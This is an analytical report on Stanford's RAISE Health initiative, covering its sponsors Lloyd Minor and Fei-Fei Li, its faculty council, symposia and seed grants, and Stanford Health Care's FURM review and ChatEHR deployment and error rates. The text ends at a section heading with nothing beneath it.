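# RAISE Health at Stanford: Lloyd Minor, Fei-Fei Li and the affiliated faculty

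## What RAISE Health is and how it is organized

RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is a Stanford University initiative on the use of artificial intelligence in biomedical research, medical education and patient care. Stanford Medicine, which includes the university's medical school and hospitals, launched it with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) on June 14, 2023. Its first leaders were Lloyd Minor, a surgeon and the dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on computer vision and then co-director of HAI. The initiative holds conferences, has produced a newsletter and awards small research grants. The hospitals, rather than RAISE Health, decide which AI tools clinicians use on patients, but this division is easy to miss because some people work on both.

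### The three Stanford bodies

Stanford Medicine is the umbrella name for the School of Medicine, Stanford Health Care and Stanford Medicine Children's Health, the three entities Minor referred to at the initiative's first symposium, according to Stanford University's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI’s role in medicine*. Its hospitals and clinics have more than 1.2 million outpatient visits a year.

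The School of Medicine trains doctors and does research. Minor, who was both its dean and the university's vice president for medical affairs in June 2025, answers to the university's leadership. Stanford Health Care, the adult hospital and clinic system, is a nonprofit corporation with its own board and its own president and chief executive. An undated notice from Redesign Health, a company whose board David Entwistle joined, names him as president and chief executive. HAI, which dates from 2019 and merged with Stanford Data Science in May 2026, draws on all of Stanford's schools, so the medical dean has no authority over it. It treats no patients. Stanford does not describe RAISE Health as having authority over any of the three.

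Stanford HAI's 2023 launch announcement justified the joint initiative by citing the speed of recent advances and public unease about AI. In a Pew survey, a majority of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider used AI. Minor, in *Defining AI’s place in health and medicine*, added that AI had already fallen short in biomedical research, typically because of biased or otherwise faulty data, and that the initiative should help remove health inequalities rather than deepen them. In *Leading AI’s Biomedical Revolution*, a 2025 magazine interview in Brunswick Social Value Review, Stanford Medicine's chief strategy officer, Priya Singh, argued that a single organization can set its own internal standards, but AI in health also needs guidelines that hospitals, universities and companies share. These are the founders' own accounts, so they are better evidence of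 what the founders wanted than of the need for a new body.

According to the announcement, RAISE Health would build a "go-to platform" on the responsible use of medical AI, draw up a framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and hold regular meetings of experts and decision makers from different fields. Stanford HAI promised that the platform would be a "trusted repository" of standards, tools, models, data, research and best practices from Stanford and well beyond it.

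### Executive sponsors and the Faculty Research Council

RAISE Health has two tiers. The upper tier consists of two executive sponsors, one from Stanford Medicine and one from HAI. In March 2026, Stanford Medicine still listed Minor and Li as the sponsors on the initiative's home page. News releases tend to call them co-leads, but by June 2025 Armitage (2025), in *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics*, called James Landay a co-lead. Landay is a computer scientist and co-director of HAI with Li.

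The Faculty Research Council is below the sponsors and has its own co-leads. Stanford's public descriptions do not specify what the council decides. RAISE Health may require grant recipients to present their results at council meetings, among other venues.

Four professors led the faculty side in 2023, and each contributed a short statement to Stanford Medicine's *Cautiously optimistic*. Russ Altman, a physician and bioengineer, wanted AI that needs less electricity and data, because the amount it now needs leaves the field to "large, rich tech companies". Sylvia Plevritis, chair of the biomedical data science department, was concerned that most academic institutions lack the computing power and data to do this work. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist, saw evaluation as the weak point. Koyejo's group had found that some claims of surprising "emergent" abilities in language models did not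 hold up under scrutiny. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist, warned that clinicians may not have the time to act on what an AI system finds.

The fullest membership list is Stanford Medicine's *Our Leadership*, in a copy archived in March 2026. It has eleven members.

| Member | Post as listed in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Euan Ashley | Professor of medicine, genetics and biomedical data science |
| Constance Chu | Professor and vice chair of research, orthopedic surgery |
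| Christina Curtis | Professor of medicine, genetics and biomedical data science |
| Emily Fox | Professor of statistics and computer science |
| Jeff Hancock | Professor of communication |
| Tina Hernandez-Boussard | Professor of medicine, biomedical informatics, biomedical data science and surgery |
| David Magnus | Professor of medicine and biomedical ethics |
| Michael Pfeffer | Chief information officer, Stanford Health Care and School of Medicine |
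| Sylvia Plevritis | Professor and chair, biomedical data science |
| Nigam Shah | Chief data scientist, Stanford Health Care |
| Serena Yeung | Assistant professor of biomedical data science |

Pfeffer and Shah, the members with Stanford Health Care titles, are the council's most direct link to the hospital. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor who works on the regulation of medical AI, is not listed as a member.

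The council's current leadership is less certain. Natalie Pageler, the chief medical information officer of Stanford Medicine Children's Health, probably replaced Plevritis as co-lead by mid-2025, but this is an inference from an image label and a photo caption. The archived copy lists no names under its co-leads heading. It lists none under executive sponsors either, although the home page from the same month names both sponsors, so the gap probably comes from the archiving and not from vacant posts. Plevritis appears among the ordinary members, beside an image labeled "Natalie Pageler". At the June 2025 symposium, Stanford Medicine billed one panel as a discussion among "RAISE Health faculty leaders", and a photo caption in Armitage names Langlotz, Altman, Koyejo and Pageler on a panel about the year's advances.

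### From one symposium to Health AI Week

Meetings have been the most visible part of the work. The first RAISE Health symposium, a half-day event on May 14, 2024, had nearly 4,000 attendees, presumably including people watching online. At the symposium, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said that adoption of any digital health tool depends on four questions: Does it work? Does it work in this particular institution? Who pays for it? Who is liable?

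Shah estimates that getting the science right for one model takes about ten years. If each of 123 residency and fellowship programs tested and deployed a single model that rigorously at every site, it would cost $138 billion. He concluded that medicine has to find a cheaper way to do good evaluation at scale, and that this will take partnerships, because the people skilled in rigorous evaluation work in different places from those skilled in scaling it.

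Three other AI events took place on campus around the same time, and the initiative's newsletter called the result an unofficial "artificial intelligence health week". A year later it was official. From June 2 to 6, 2025, thousands of people attended six events in person or online:

- the RAISE Health Symposium
- a symposium on AI in medical imaging
- a pediatric symposium from the same imaging center
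- a symposium on AI in medical education
- a leadership summit of the Coalition for Health AI, a national group that writes voluntary guidance
- a closed-door policy workshop that HAI ran

The 2026 edition, from June 1 to 5, had eight events. Stanford University's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week* lists new events on mental health, the life sciences and translational research (turning laboratory findings into treatments), along with a summit for academics and industry. The eight did not include the policy workshop or the coalition's summit.

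Stanford's calendar of health AI events has grown from one event to eight, but RAISE Health itself has grown less than that. The initiative has one slot in the calendar, its own symposium, which filled a single morning in both 2025 and 2026. Stanford described the 2025 week as "presented by RAISE Health", but in 2026 Stanford Medicine named itself and Stanford University as the hosts.

Some speakers at the symposium have questioned the standard reassurances about health care AI. In 2025, Koyejo said that only 5% of health care AI studies use real patient data, and that 95% of evaluations look at accuracy while 16% look at bias or fairness. Andrea Downing, co-founder of the patient advocacy group The Light Collective, described much patient involvement as "very performative", with patients sitting on a committee that has little to do with their community's needs. In 2026, Robert Wachter, chair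 of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, disputed the idea that a human reviewer makes AI safe. He argued that people are bad at staying vigilant, and that a doctor who has seen a model get 25 cases right in a row will not check the 26th carefully.

Companies that sell AI have also had prominent places. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave the 2025 keynote, and Stanford University's *RAISE Health Symposium* advertised Nate Gross, OpenAI's vice president of health, as a lead speaker for 2026. This is to be expected, since the meeting is meant to bring industry and medicine together. Stanford's accounts of the three symposia record opinions and research findings, but no decision or standard that the participants agreed on.

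### The five seed grants

RAISE Health also awards small seed grants. It opened its first call for proposals in August 2024, and *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced* (Armitage, 2025) listed the five winners on March 18, 2025. Each project could receive up to $100,000 for one year, for a total of up to $500,000, less an 8% charge for infrastructure.

Stanford Medicine's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* describes the projects. Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Lu Tian are building a new comorbidity index, a score that sums up a patient's other illnesses so that doctors and researchers can account for them when judging a treatment. The most common index dates from 1987 and leaves out mental illness, substance abuse and social circumstances. Jeff Hancock's team planned to study trust in primary care AI through focus groups and interviews with 120 Black, Latino and Asian American participants.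 It would then develop a questionnaire for measuring trust and test it on three groups of 1,300 Spanish and Mandarin speakers.

Nigam Shah's project, CuraBench, is software that generates benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Standardized tests miss much of the complexity of patient care, and assembling realistic cases by hand is slow. CuraBench uses real health data to produce synthetic cases, which a hospital can adjust to its own specialties and patients. Curtis Langlotz leads a fourth project, a curriculum called IMPACT. It would teach everyone from preclinical students to practicing clinicians AI skills, including how to judge whether a model is relevant and safe for their patients. The fifth grant went to Sneha Jain, of the cardiovascular medicine department, for work on detecting calcium in the heart's arteries.

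Four of these five projects have a principal investigator who has been a RAISE Health council member or co-leader. Hernandez-Boussard, Hancock and Shah are on the March 2026 list of council members, and Langlotz was one of the 2023 co-leaders. Koyejo, another 2023 co-leader, is a co-investigator on CuraBench. The council list dates from a year after the awards, so some of the members may have joined after winning.

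The 2024 call from RAISE Health lists six selection criteria: innovation and impact, fit with the initiative's goals, feasibility, the mix of disciplines, the team's qualifications, and the chance that the work continues after the grant ends. Applicants also had to write a page on the ethical and social problems their project might cause, for a separate ethics and society review. Armitage attributes the selection to "the RAISE Health team". Neither the call nor the announcement names the reviewers, gives the number of applicants or mentions a rule that council members must recuse themselves when a fellow member applies. The overlap does not show favoritism, because the council includes many of the Stanford faculty who work on these questions, and they would be expected to apply and to write strong proposals. But outsiders cannot check, and a published recusal rule would remove much of the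 doubt.

Jain's grant illustrates where the initiative's reach ends. Calcium in the heart's arteries is an early sign of heart disease. Doctors can look for it with a dedicated CT scan, but few patients get one and insurance often does not cover it. The calcium is also visible on the chest CT scans that millions of people have for other reasons, but it often goes unreported, so the patient never learns of the risk. Jain's team has an AI tool that finds the calcium on those scans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it.

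The grant pays for three pieces of work. The team tests the algorithm on a new group, people in lung cancer screening, whose smoking history puts them at high risk of heart disease. It studies the ethical and legal implications of a program that looks for heart risk in patients who came in for something else. It also starts to build a clinical program that would give preventive cardiology care to the people the algorithm flags.

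A research grant alone cannot support that last piece. Someone has to run the tool on the hospital's scans, tell patients about a finding they did not ask for, and give them an appointment with a clinician who can treat it. Stanford Health Care's governance group also assesses every new AI tool before adoption, according to *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably*, using a review called FURM to check whether the tool is fair, useful and reliable. Neither FDA clearance nor a RAISE Health award replaces this review. The grant rules also generally exclude spending on general staff or administrative support, which a permanent program would need. Jain's team acknowledges that of the more than 1,000 health AI algorithms the FDA has approved or cleared, only a handful have reached clinical use in a way that helps patients.

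### How far the three tasks have come

Of the three tasks from 2023, RAISE Health has clearly carried out the meetings, but the resource platform exists only in part. Stanford Medicine published twelve monthly issues of the *RAISE Health Newsletter* between April 2024 and March 2025, with short explanations of terms, summaries of Stanford research and event news. Recordings of the symposia are free to watch. As of March 2026, the newsletter archive had no issue from the past year, and Stanford Medicine's *Upcoming Events* still advertised the symposium of May 2024. The home page offered news, symposium highlights and a newsletter sign-up, which fall well short of a repository of standards, tools, models and data.

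There is no sign of the ethical framework. In March 2026, nearly three years after the launch, Stanford Medicine still described this task on the home page as work in progress: "Defining a structured framework for ethical health AI standards and safeguards". Of the three documents that come close, one is a summary report on the 2024 symposium, which describes the panels and working groups, and another is "an ethical framework for biomedical AI", which the March 2025 newsletter mentions in one line without attribution.

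The third is the 2024 grant call, where RAISE Health defined the three adjectives in its name. Responsible AI is transparent, fair and accountable, protects privacy and supports the clinician's decisions. Safe AI is reliable and accurate across the broad range of conditions in which people will use it. Equitable AI benefits the whole community, including groups that medical research has under-represented. These aims are reasonable, but they come with no test, threshold or procedure that a hospital could use to accept or reject a product.

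Stanford Health Care has a working procedure, FURM, which it offers to other health systems, but it does not mention RAISE Health when it sets out its AI principles. Singh's interview in Brunswick Social Value Review suggests that FURM was meant to cover AI inside Stanford's own system, while RAISE Health was meant to be one of the efforts to create standards that other institutions would share, though those standards have not appeared.

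Stanford does not appear to have published a budget for RAISE Health or a list of its staff either, so it is hard to say whether the framework is late because of a lack of money, people or agreement. The grants are the only spending whose amount is public, and they are continuing. Stanford HAI's *RAISE Health Seed Grants* opened a second round on November 2, 2026, with applications due by January 19, 2027. The terms are the same as in 2024: five one-year grants of up to $100,000 each, with a particular interest in methods for evaluating fair algorithms, the ethics and law of medical AI, and education.

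## The executive sponsors: Lloyd Minor, Fei-Fei Li and James Landay

Stanford does not appear to have published what an executive sponsor of RAISE Health has the authority to decide. The sponsors have opened symposia and spoken for the initiative, and when Armitage announced the first seed grants, Minor and Landay provided the supporting statements. Most of a sponsor's influence comes from the person's other job. Even without RAISE Health, the dean of a medical school can change what its students learn, and the head of HAI can steer researchers and money toward medicine.

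### Minor's two posts and the hospitals

Minor researches balance and the inner ear. In 1998 he and colleagues described superior canal dehiscence syndrome, in which an opening in the bone over part of the inner ear lets sound or pressure cause dizziness. He later developed an operation for it. He was provost of Johns Hopkins University before he became Stanford's dean in December 2012, according to Stanford University's *Lloyd B. Minor, MD*. He has also been vice president for medical affairs since August 2023, two months after RAISE Health began. His director's biography at Caris Life Sciences, *Lloyd B. Minor, MD*, still listed him in both posts in October 2026.

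The dean's authority is strongest inside the school. Stanford Medicine's defining principles give him primary responsibility for the faculty and physicians, including their selection and pay, and for their research and teaching, which covers the training of residents. One result is a curriculum on AI. WBUR (2025) reported in December that Stanford would require all its medical and physician assistant students to take it.

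The vice presidency gives Minor a say over the hospitals. Under Stanford Medicine's *1.4 The Medical Center*, the vice president sits on the boards of both the adult and the children's hospital and nominates the chief executive of each. The hospital's board must approve the nominee and can later remove the chief executive, who reports to both the board and the vice president. The rules use the title "Vice President for the Medical Center", which is not quite Minor's, so some details may have changed. But a 2024 copy of The Org's *Board of Directors* lists Minor among Stanford Health Care's directors.

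Minor does not run the hospitals. The university is Stanford Health Care's sole corporate member, roughly the nonprofit equivalent of a sole shareholder, according to an old credit note from Fitch, but the two have separate boards. Amit Sinha, a Goldman Sachs investor and university trustee, became chair of the hospital's board on January 1, 2026, according to Stanford Medicine's *Goldman Sachs partner Amit Sinha new chair of Stanford Health Care’s board* (2026). David Entwistle was still president and chief executive that month. The defining principles make the chief executives responsible for operations, but the dean and other senior leaders of the school must agree before any part of Stanford Medicine starts a "major initiative", a term the principles do not define. A hospital-wide AI system might qualify, but a tool that flags one disease on one kind of scan probably would not.

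The medical school and the hospitals are also linked financially. Stanford Health Care had almost $9 billion in operating revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the California Health Facilities Financing Authority's *Bond Financing Program Executive Summary* (2025). It pays the university for the work that medical school physicians do in its hospital and clinics, and it separately transferred $104.8 million to the university that year. Stanford Medicine's principles describe the flow of revenue between the hospitals and the school as critical to the school's survival. The dean therefore has good reason to negotiate with the hospitals instead of trying to overrule them.

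As vice president, Minor serves at the will of the university's president, and an organization chart from Stanford University (2017) places the medical dean under the provost.

### Who has held the HAI seat

Li helped create ImageNet, a large database of labeled images that many people credit with starting the modern boom in deep learning. She founded HAI in 2019 with Landay, former provost John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Chris Manning. Part of her contribution to RAISE Health was HAI's network, which by May 2026 had more than 400 scholars and $60 million in cumulative grant funding. RAISE Health's first round of seed grants totaled less than 1% of that sum.

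Her own place in the initiative has become hard to pin down. An archived copy of Stanford HAI's *Leadership* from February 2025 lists her as on leave from her professorship, though still a co-director of the institute, with Landay as an acting co-director. Stanford's dated statements give this sequence:

| Date | What Stanford published |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Li and Minor launch RAISE Health as co-leads |
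| May 2024 | Li and Minor open the first symposium |
| February 2025 | Li is on leave from her professorship; Landay is acting co-director of HAI |
| March 2025 | Landay speaks for HAI, beside Minor, on the seed grants |
| June 2025 | Landay appears at the symposium as "RAISE co-lead" |
| March 2026 | The RAISE Health home page names Li as executive sponsor |
| May 2026 | Landay heads the merged HAI; Li moves to advisory roles |

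The simplest explanation is that Landay stood in for Li during her leave and then stayed on. The March 2026 home page is only weak evidence against this, since other parts of the site were badly out of date. But Stanford Medicine's home page advertised a highlights video from the June 2025 symposium, so someone had edited it after the event and left Li's name in place. Li may have kept the formal title while Landay did the public work.

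No later RAISE Health page seems to settle who HAI's sponsor is. Stanford's account of the June 2026 symposium mentions Minor being on stage but doesn't identify a sponsor from HAI. Landay is probably HAI's sponsor in practice, since he now runs the institute, but Stanford has not said so.

Besides its executive sponsor, HAI had ties to RAISE Health through Russ Altman and Curtis Langlotz. Both were among the initiative's four faculty leaders in 2023, and both were associate directors of HAI in February 2025.

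### The 2026 merger

Stanford combined HAI with Stanford Data Science on May 4, 2026, and kept the HAI name (Stanford HAI, *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*, 2026). Stanford Data Science contributed a fellowship program for young researchers and Marlowe, a high-performance computing cluster. Emmanuel Candès, who had launched Stanford Data Science, became an associate director in charge of computing resources.

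Landay has worked on human-centered computing for three decades. His earlier work closest to medicine was UbiFit, a forerunner of fitness trackers from the early 2000s. He wants researchers to weigh a system's effects on users, communities and society from the start of a project through maintenance.

In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), Landay gave health care delivery as his first example of a problem that needs large, often sensitive datasets and AI at scale. He plans to support teams of 20 to 30 people, including faculty, students, research engineers, data scientists and program managers. RAISE Health's grants are far too small for this, since $100,000 split among 20 people is $5,000 each. Marlowe could be more useful to medical researchers, given Sylvia Plevritis's complaint in 2023 that most universities lack the computing power for this work. HAI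 did not mention RAISE Health in either account of the merger, so it is unclear whether the initiative will get any of these resources.

Landay also wants HAI to be open, with public code, data and models, because people cannot judge whether a system is safe without knowing what is in it. This is hard in medicine because a hospital cannot simply publish its patients' records. But at a medical imaging symposium in June 2026, the Stanford dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou argued that most clinical datasets are closed and yield a single publication each, while a rare open collection of skin images has had far more scientific and commercial impact, as Stanford University reported.

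Li no longer runs an institute in the merged structure, but she has a wider remit at Stanford. She is special advisor on AI to the university's president, Jonathan Levin, a post that covers research, partnerships, education and student careers in all seven schools, including the medical school. She also co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, who described the council's job as giving an outside perspective and helping to find resources. She remains HAI's founding director and a senior fellow.

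### What Minor and Li want changed

The best direct comparison of their views dates from 2023, when Stanford Medicine asked RAISE Health's leaders the same questions about the future of AI. Minor said medicine was in the "wow" phase of the technology and would very quickly need informed and consistent policies on how people develop, use and evaluate it over the long term. He pointed out that errors in health care can change lives.

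Li was more concerned with AI's funding and oversight. She thought the "huge asymmetry" between public and private investment was unhealthy for the country. She argued that public money suits curiosity-driven research across disciplines, and that without it society would lose new drugs and treatments. She also called for trusted organizations to assess AI, much as the FDA assesses medicines.

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker produces good evidence, but Li did not say whether her evaluators should be able to block a product. Without that power, they would be closer to a consumer testing service, which can be useful only if hospitals and the public heed the results.

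Minor has since put more weight on obstacles inside health care. At the June 2025 symposium he named misaligned incentives, inadequate evaluation, outdated education and siloed data. He made a similar case in a Harvard Business Review essay, which Becker's Hospital Review summarized in *Stanford medical school dean outlines 3 urgent AI priorities*. He wrote that without deep reform of infrastructure, payment and clinical workflows, AI could amplify inefficiency and inequity, and even good inventions might stay in the laboratory or reach only people who can afford them. Payment can be an obstacle because a hospital paid per visit may lose revenue if it buys a tool that makes visits unnecessary, however well the tool works.

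The two positions are compatible and overlap on evaluation. Minor's diagnosis is more specific to medicine, and it implies that better models will not be enough. But he can do more about some of the obstacles than others. He has started to change education at Stanford, and he can press for better evaluation and shared data within Stanford Medicine. Insurers and governments largely set the payment rules, and a symposium or a seed grant will not change those. The public investment Li calls for likewise depends on legislators.

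They have said less about regulation in 2026. In *How AI Can Bring Humanity Back to Healthcare with Lloyd Minor*, an episode of the Remarkable People podcast released by early March, Minor spoke mainly about precision health, his term for predicting and preventing disease instead of reacting to it, with AI as one of the tools. In May, Li repeated her support for fundamental research and open science and said Stanford must build new capacity, including the infrastructure that serious AI research now needs. She did not return to the idea of an FDA-like evaluator.

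### Li's research on hospital sensors

Li's medical research has centered on ambient intelligence, which combines sensors in a room with software that detects what the people there are doing. It is different from an ambient scribe, which listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. Hospitals record test results and prescriptions in detail, but much of what happens at the bedside goes unrecorded, such as whether staff clean their hands or how often a patient gets up. Human observers can count these things, but they are expensive and can't watch every room all day.

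Many of these systems use depth sensors, which measure the distance to each point in the room, so the images show the shapes of bodies and furniture without color or much facial detail. People label recorded clips by what is happening in them, and a neural network learns which patterns go with which label. The researchers then test the network on clips that weren't used to train it.

Serena Yeung, a member of RAISE Health's Faculty Research Council, published an early study with Li and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2019. They wanted to detect when intensive care patients were moving, because patients who get moving early have a lower risk of lasting impairment. Seven wall-mounted depth sensors in a Utah intensive care unit recorded 563 instances of four activities: getting into bed, out of bed, into a chair and out of a chair. The team trained its software on about two-thirds of these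 and tested it on the rest. Averaged over the four activities, the software caught about 87% of real activities (sensitivity) and correctly dismissed about 89% of the footage without them (specificity). It counted the staff involved correctly about 69% of the time.

These were good results for 2019, but not good enough to leave the software unsupervised. If patients were moving in 50 of 1,000 short video clips, a detector with those rates would find about 44 of the 50 and raise about 103 false alarms. The study also covered only one unit and did not measure whether patients recovered better. Computer vision has improved much since then, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

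Better models do not solve the privacy problem, and may make it worse. Depth images hide faces, but someone who knows which patient is in which room, or who was on shift, can often identify the people in them. Staff may reasonably worry that a hospital will use a safety system to monitor their work, and visitors may not know that a sensor is there. A hospital has to decide in advance what to store, how long to keep it and who may see it.

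The work is now based at HAI, which in May 2026 listed a center on ambient intelligence for "aging in place", in which older people stay in their own homes instead of moving into care. Sensors in the home could detect a fall or a slow decline. But a home is more private than a hospital room, and the monitoring could last for years.

### Outside roles and Stanford's disclosure rules

Minor and Li both have ties to companies. Minor joined the board of Caris Life Sciences in August 2021 and was still on it in October 2026. Caris sells molecular tests for cancer patients and uses AI to analyze the data. He joined the board of the drug company Biogen in October 2024 and serves on its audit committee, according to Biogen's biography of him, *Lloyd B. Minor, M.D* (copy from November 2025). The biography also lists him as chair of the board of the Alice L. Walton School of Medicine, a new medical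 school in Arkansas.

Minor's seat on the Caris board bears most directly on RAISE Health, because rules on medical AI could affect the company's costs and sales, and he speaks publicly about what those rules should be. There is no sign that he has favored Caris, and board service can teach a dean how companies develop tests and drugs. Still, people who hear his views on regulation should know about the seat.

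In 2024, Li co-founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. It is not a medical company, so its connection to RAISE Health is weak. Her newer role as the president's advisor raises a more direct question because it includes partnerships, and AI companies are obvious partners for Stanford.

Stanford addresses such concerns through its faculty policy on conflicts of commitment and interest. Professors must report their outside interests every year, and the university can require a plan for handling a conflict, such as keeping the professor out of a decision. Full-time faculty may do at most 13 days of outside consulting per academic quarter and may not take on significant management duties elsewhere. Professors who want to run a start-up therefore often go on leave, and Li's leave overlapped with the early period of World Labs.

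These rules are a reasonable safeguard, but they have two weaknesses here. First, the medical school's conflict-of-interest office is part of the Dean's Office, as a 2024 copy of Stanford Medicine's *Dean's Office* shows, so someone outside that office needs to review the dean's own interests. Second, professors disclose their interests to the university, not to the public. Minor's board seats are easy to find only because the companies publish them. In March 2026 the RAISE Health home page gave the sponsors' Stanford titles but none of their outside roles, which Stanford could add in a few lines.

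## Who decides which AI is used on patients: Nigam Shah and Stanford Health Care

Stanford Health Care decides whether to use an AI tool on Stanford's adult patients. Two of the people most involved, Nigam Shah and Michael Pfeffer, also sit on RAISE Health's Faculty Research Council. Shah is the hospital system's chief data scientist, and his team builds and assesses AI tools. Pfeffer is chief information officer of the hospital system and the medical school, though This Week Health's *Sandboxes, Green Buttons and ChatEHR* (2026) gave his hospital title as chief information and digital officer.

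Their council seats do not appear to carry any authority over the hospital's tools, and Stanford Medicine's membership list mentions no role in approving them. The hospital used its own channels to approve ChatEHR, software that lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team took its pilot results to the executive leadership in August 2025 and got permission for a rollout that began on September 9. The paper credits executives from across Stanford Medicine with overseeing AI, so leaders of the medical school may have a say too.

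RAISE Health's influence comes earlier, through research funding. For example, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of medical AI, lists a 2024 RAISE Health seed grant among its funding sources. Research like this may change what hospitals test for.

### What a FURM assessment examines

Stanford Health Care's review, the FURM assessment, starts from the idea that an accurate model can still be useless. The founding paper, *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan et al., 2024), argues that a model's effect depends on its output, the rule for acting on that output, and whether staff have the capacity to act. The review therefore covers the whole plan for using the model.

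To estimate usefulness, the team simulates the plan before it starts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a week and the clinic has 20 free appointments. A more sensitive model that flags 130 would help no more patients until the clinic adds appointments. Stanford Health Care describes a simulator called APLUS that models these constraints. Researchers used it to study screening for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs.

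Primary care doctors often miss peripheral artery disease because its symptoms are vague. In Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, the developers describe a tool that shows clinicians their high-risk patients and a quick route to testing and treatment. Without that route, a risk score leaves a busy doctor with more work. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* includes early detection of the disease among the uses that FURM has covered.

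A financial projection then estimates whether the hospital can afford to keep the tool running. For the ethics review, researchers at HEAL-AI, a Stanford lab, interview the people a tool would affect. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, they look for conflicts between what developers, hospital staff and patients expect, and recommend changes. For example, a hospital might value a tool because it frees beds, while patients worry about being discharged too soon. The method is still developing, and Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* describes outside funding to make it more practical and centered on patients.

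In the rest of the assessment, the team checks whether the hospital's computer systems can support the tool, designs the deployment and writes a plan for monitoring results.

Callahan and colleagues assessed six tools, which could each affect from several dozen to tens of thousands of patients a year. Two had moved into planning and implementation by early 2024. The review evidently influenced which tools went ahead, although some of the other four may just have been scheduled for later.

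### The approval process in 2026

FURM is now part of the Responsible AI Lifecycle, a larger process that Stanford Health Care set up in 2023. The process sorts proposals by risk, determines which assessments each one needs and includes monitoring after launch. Christopher Sharp, a co-author of the ChatEHR report, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* that a proposal goes through the process whether it arrives as a problem or a finished product. The hospital's chief executive, David Entwistle, prefers to start with the problem. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, he advised executives to ignore the "glitz and glamour" and ask what their organization needs to improve.

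The hospital requires the review. If it were only advice, a department with its own budget could buy a tool anyway.

After launch, the team monitors whether the software runs without errors, whether its answers are right, and whether anyone acts on them. For a tool with a fixed task, clinicians first label a set of real cases with the correct answers, and the team tests the tool on those cases. The team repeats the test whenever a company updates or withdraws the underlying model.

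One of the tools in use looks for patients who could move to a unit that Stanford runs at Sequoia Hospital for people who need less intensive care. Case managers would otherwise have to find these patients by reading about 120 more charts a day, which is roughly four hours of work, according to Shah and colleagues. That is two minutes a chart, but Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, updated in August 2026, gives 5 to 20 minutes a chart for what appears to be the same task, so the true saving could be at least ten hours a day.

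The labor is worth only about $100,000 a year. Most of the estimated benefit is new revenue of at least $2.4 million from 1,700 transfers a year, each of which frees a bed in the main hospital for a sicker patient. The software adds this revenue only if staff would otherwise have missed those patients or found them later. There is also little evidence of its accuracy. Shah and colleagues give no performance score because the hospital launched the tool before it was consistently collecting clinicians' feedback.

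A second tool, which screens for patients who might benefit from hospice care in the hospital, has better data. It goes through 600 charts to find 10 to 40 candidates and saves 18 to 20 hours of reading a day. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of its suggestions, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to hospice. There can be good reasons for this, since patients may decline. At those rates, clinicians would agree with about 81 of every 100 suggestions and about 16 would lead to a referral, so the tool would look about five times as useful if judged by agreement instead of referrals.

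### ChatEHR: use, errors and savings

Both of these tools run on ChatEHR. Stanford had already given staff a secure chatbot, SecureGPT, in January 2024, but they had to copy and paste text into it from the patient's chart. ChatEHR is inside the electronic health record. A clinician opens a tab, selects the types of data and the period to include, and enters a question. The software assembles the record and sends it to a language model with instructions to rely only on that record. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it, processes the pieces in parallel and combines the answers. Most responses took under 20 seconds.

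Shah led the team that developed it, according to Stanford University (2025). The hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who must first watch a training video. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and held 23,000 sessions. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to the Shah Lab. About 60% of usage came from automated tasks such as the two screening tools, and 40% from people typing questions.

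Users most often ask ChatEHR to summarize a patient's history, but some search for something specific. In one case, a pathologist had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without reaching a firm diagnosis. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led to a specialist review and a definite answer.

Errors are common, however. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries from September to December 2025 and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the record, and 1.60 were inaccuracies that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none. In an earlier sample from the pilot, typical mistakes were putting events in the wrong order, confusing lab values and attributing actions to the wrong person.

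These counts are estimates because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the summaries. It compared each part of a summary with the most similar passages in the record, so it could flag a true statement if the search missed the right passage. An average also counts harmless and dangerous errors together. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital would have to repeat the measurement to know.

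The training video tells users to verify answers. Shah and colleagues expect users to do this less as they get used to the tool, the problem Robert Wachter raised at the 2026 symposium. They plan to add citations that link each fact to its place in the record, which would make checking faster but not remove the need for it.

The team estimates $6 million in savings in the first year. About $2.2 million of that comes from typed questions, assuming that 100 daily users ask three questions each and save ten minutes per question, with their time valued at $120 an hour. The language models cost about $20,000 a year, plus staff time that the team did not price.

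The figure of ten minutes per question is an assumption, and at two minutes the same calculation gives about $440,000. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot of a different tool at the Sequoia unit, which gives reason for caution. Physicians there reported significantly less burnout, but the time they saved was modest compared with what they perceived. Lower burnout is valuable, but it should not be budgeted as time saved.

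Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the minutes saved often come in fragments too short for other work. Calling the $6 million "savings" is therefore generous, since the largest items they list are staff time and new revenue, neither of which means that the hospital spends less.

### How Shah's group tests medical models

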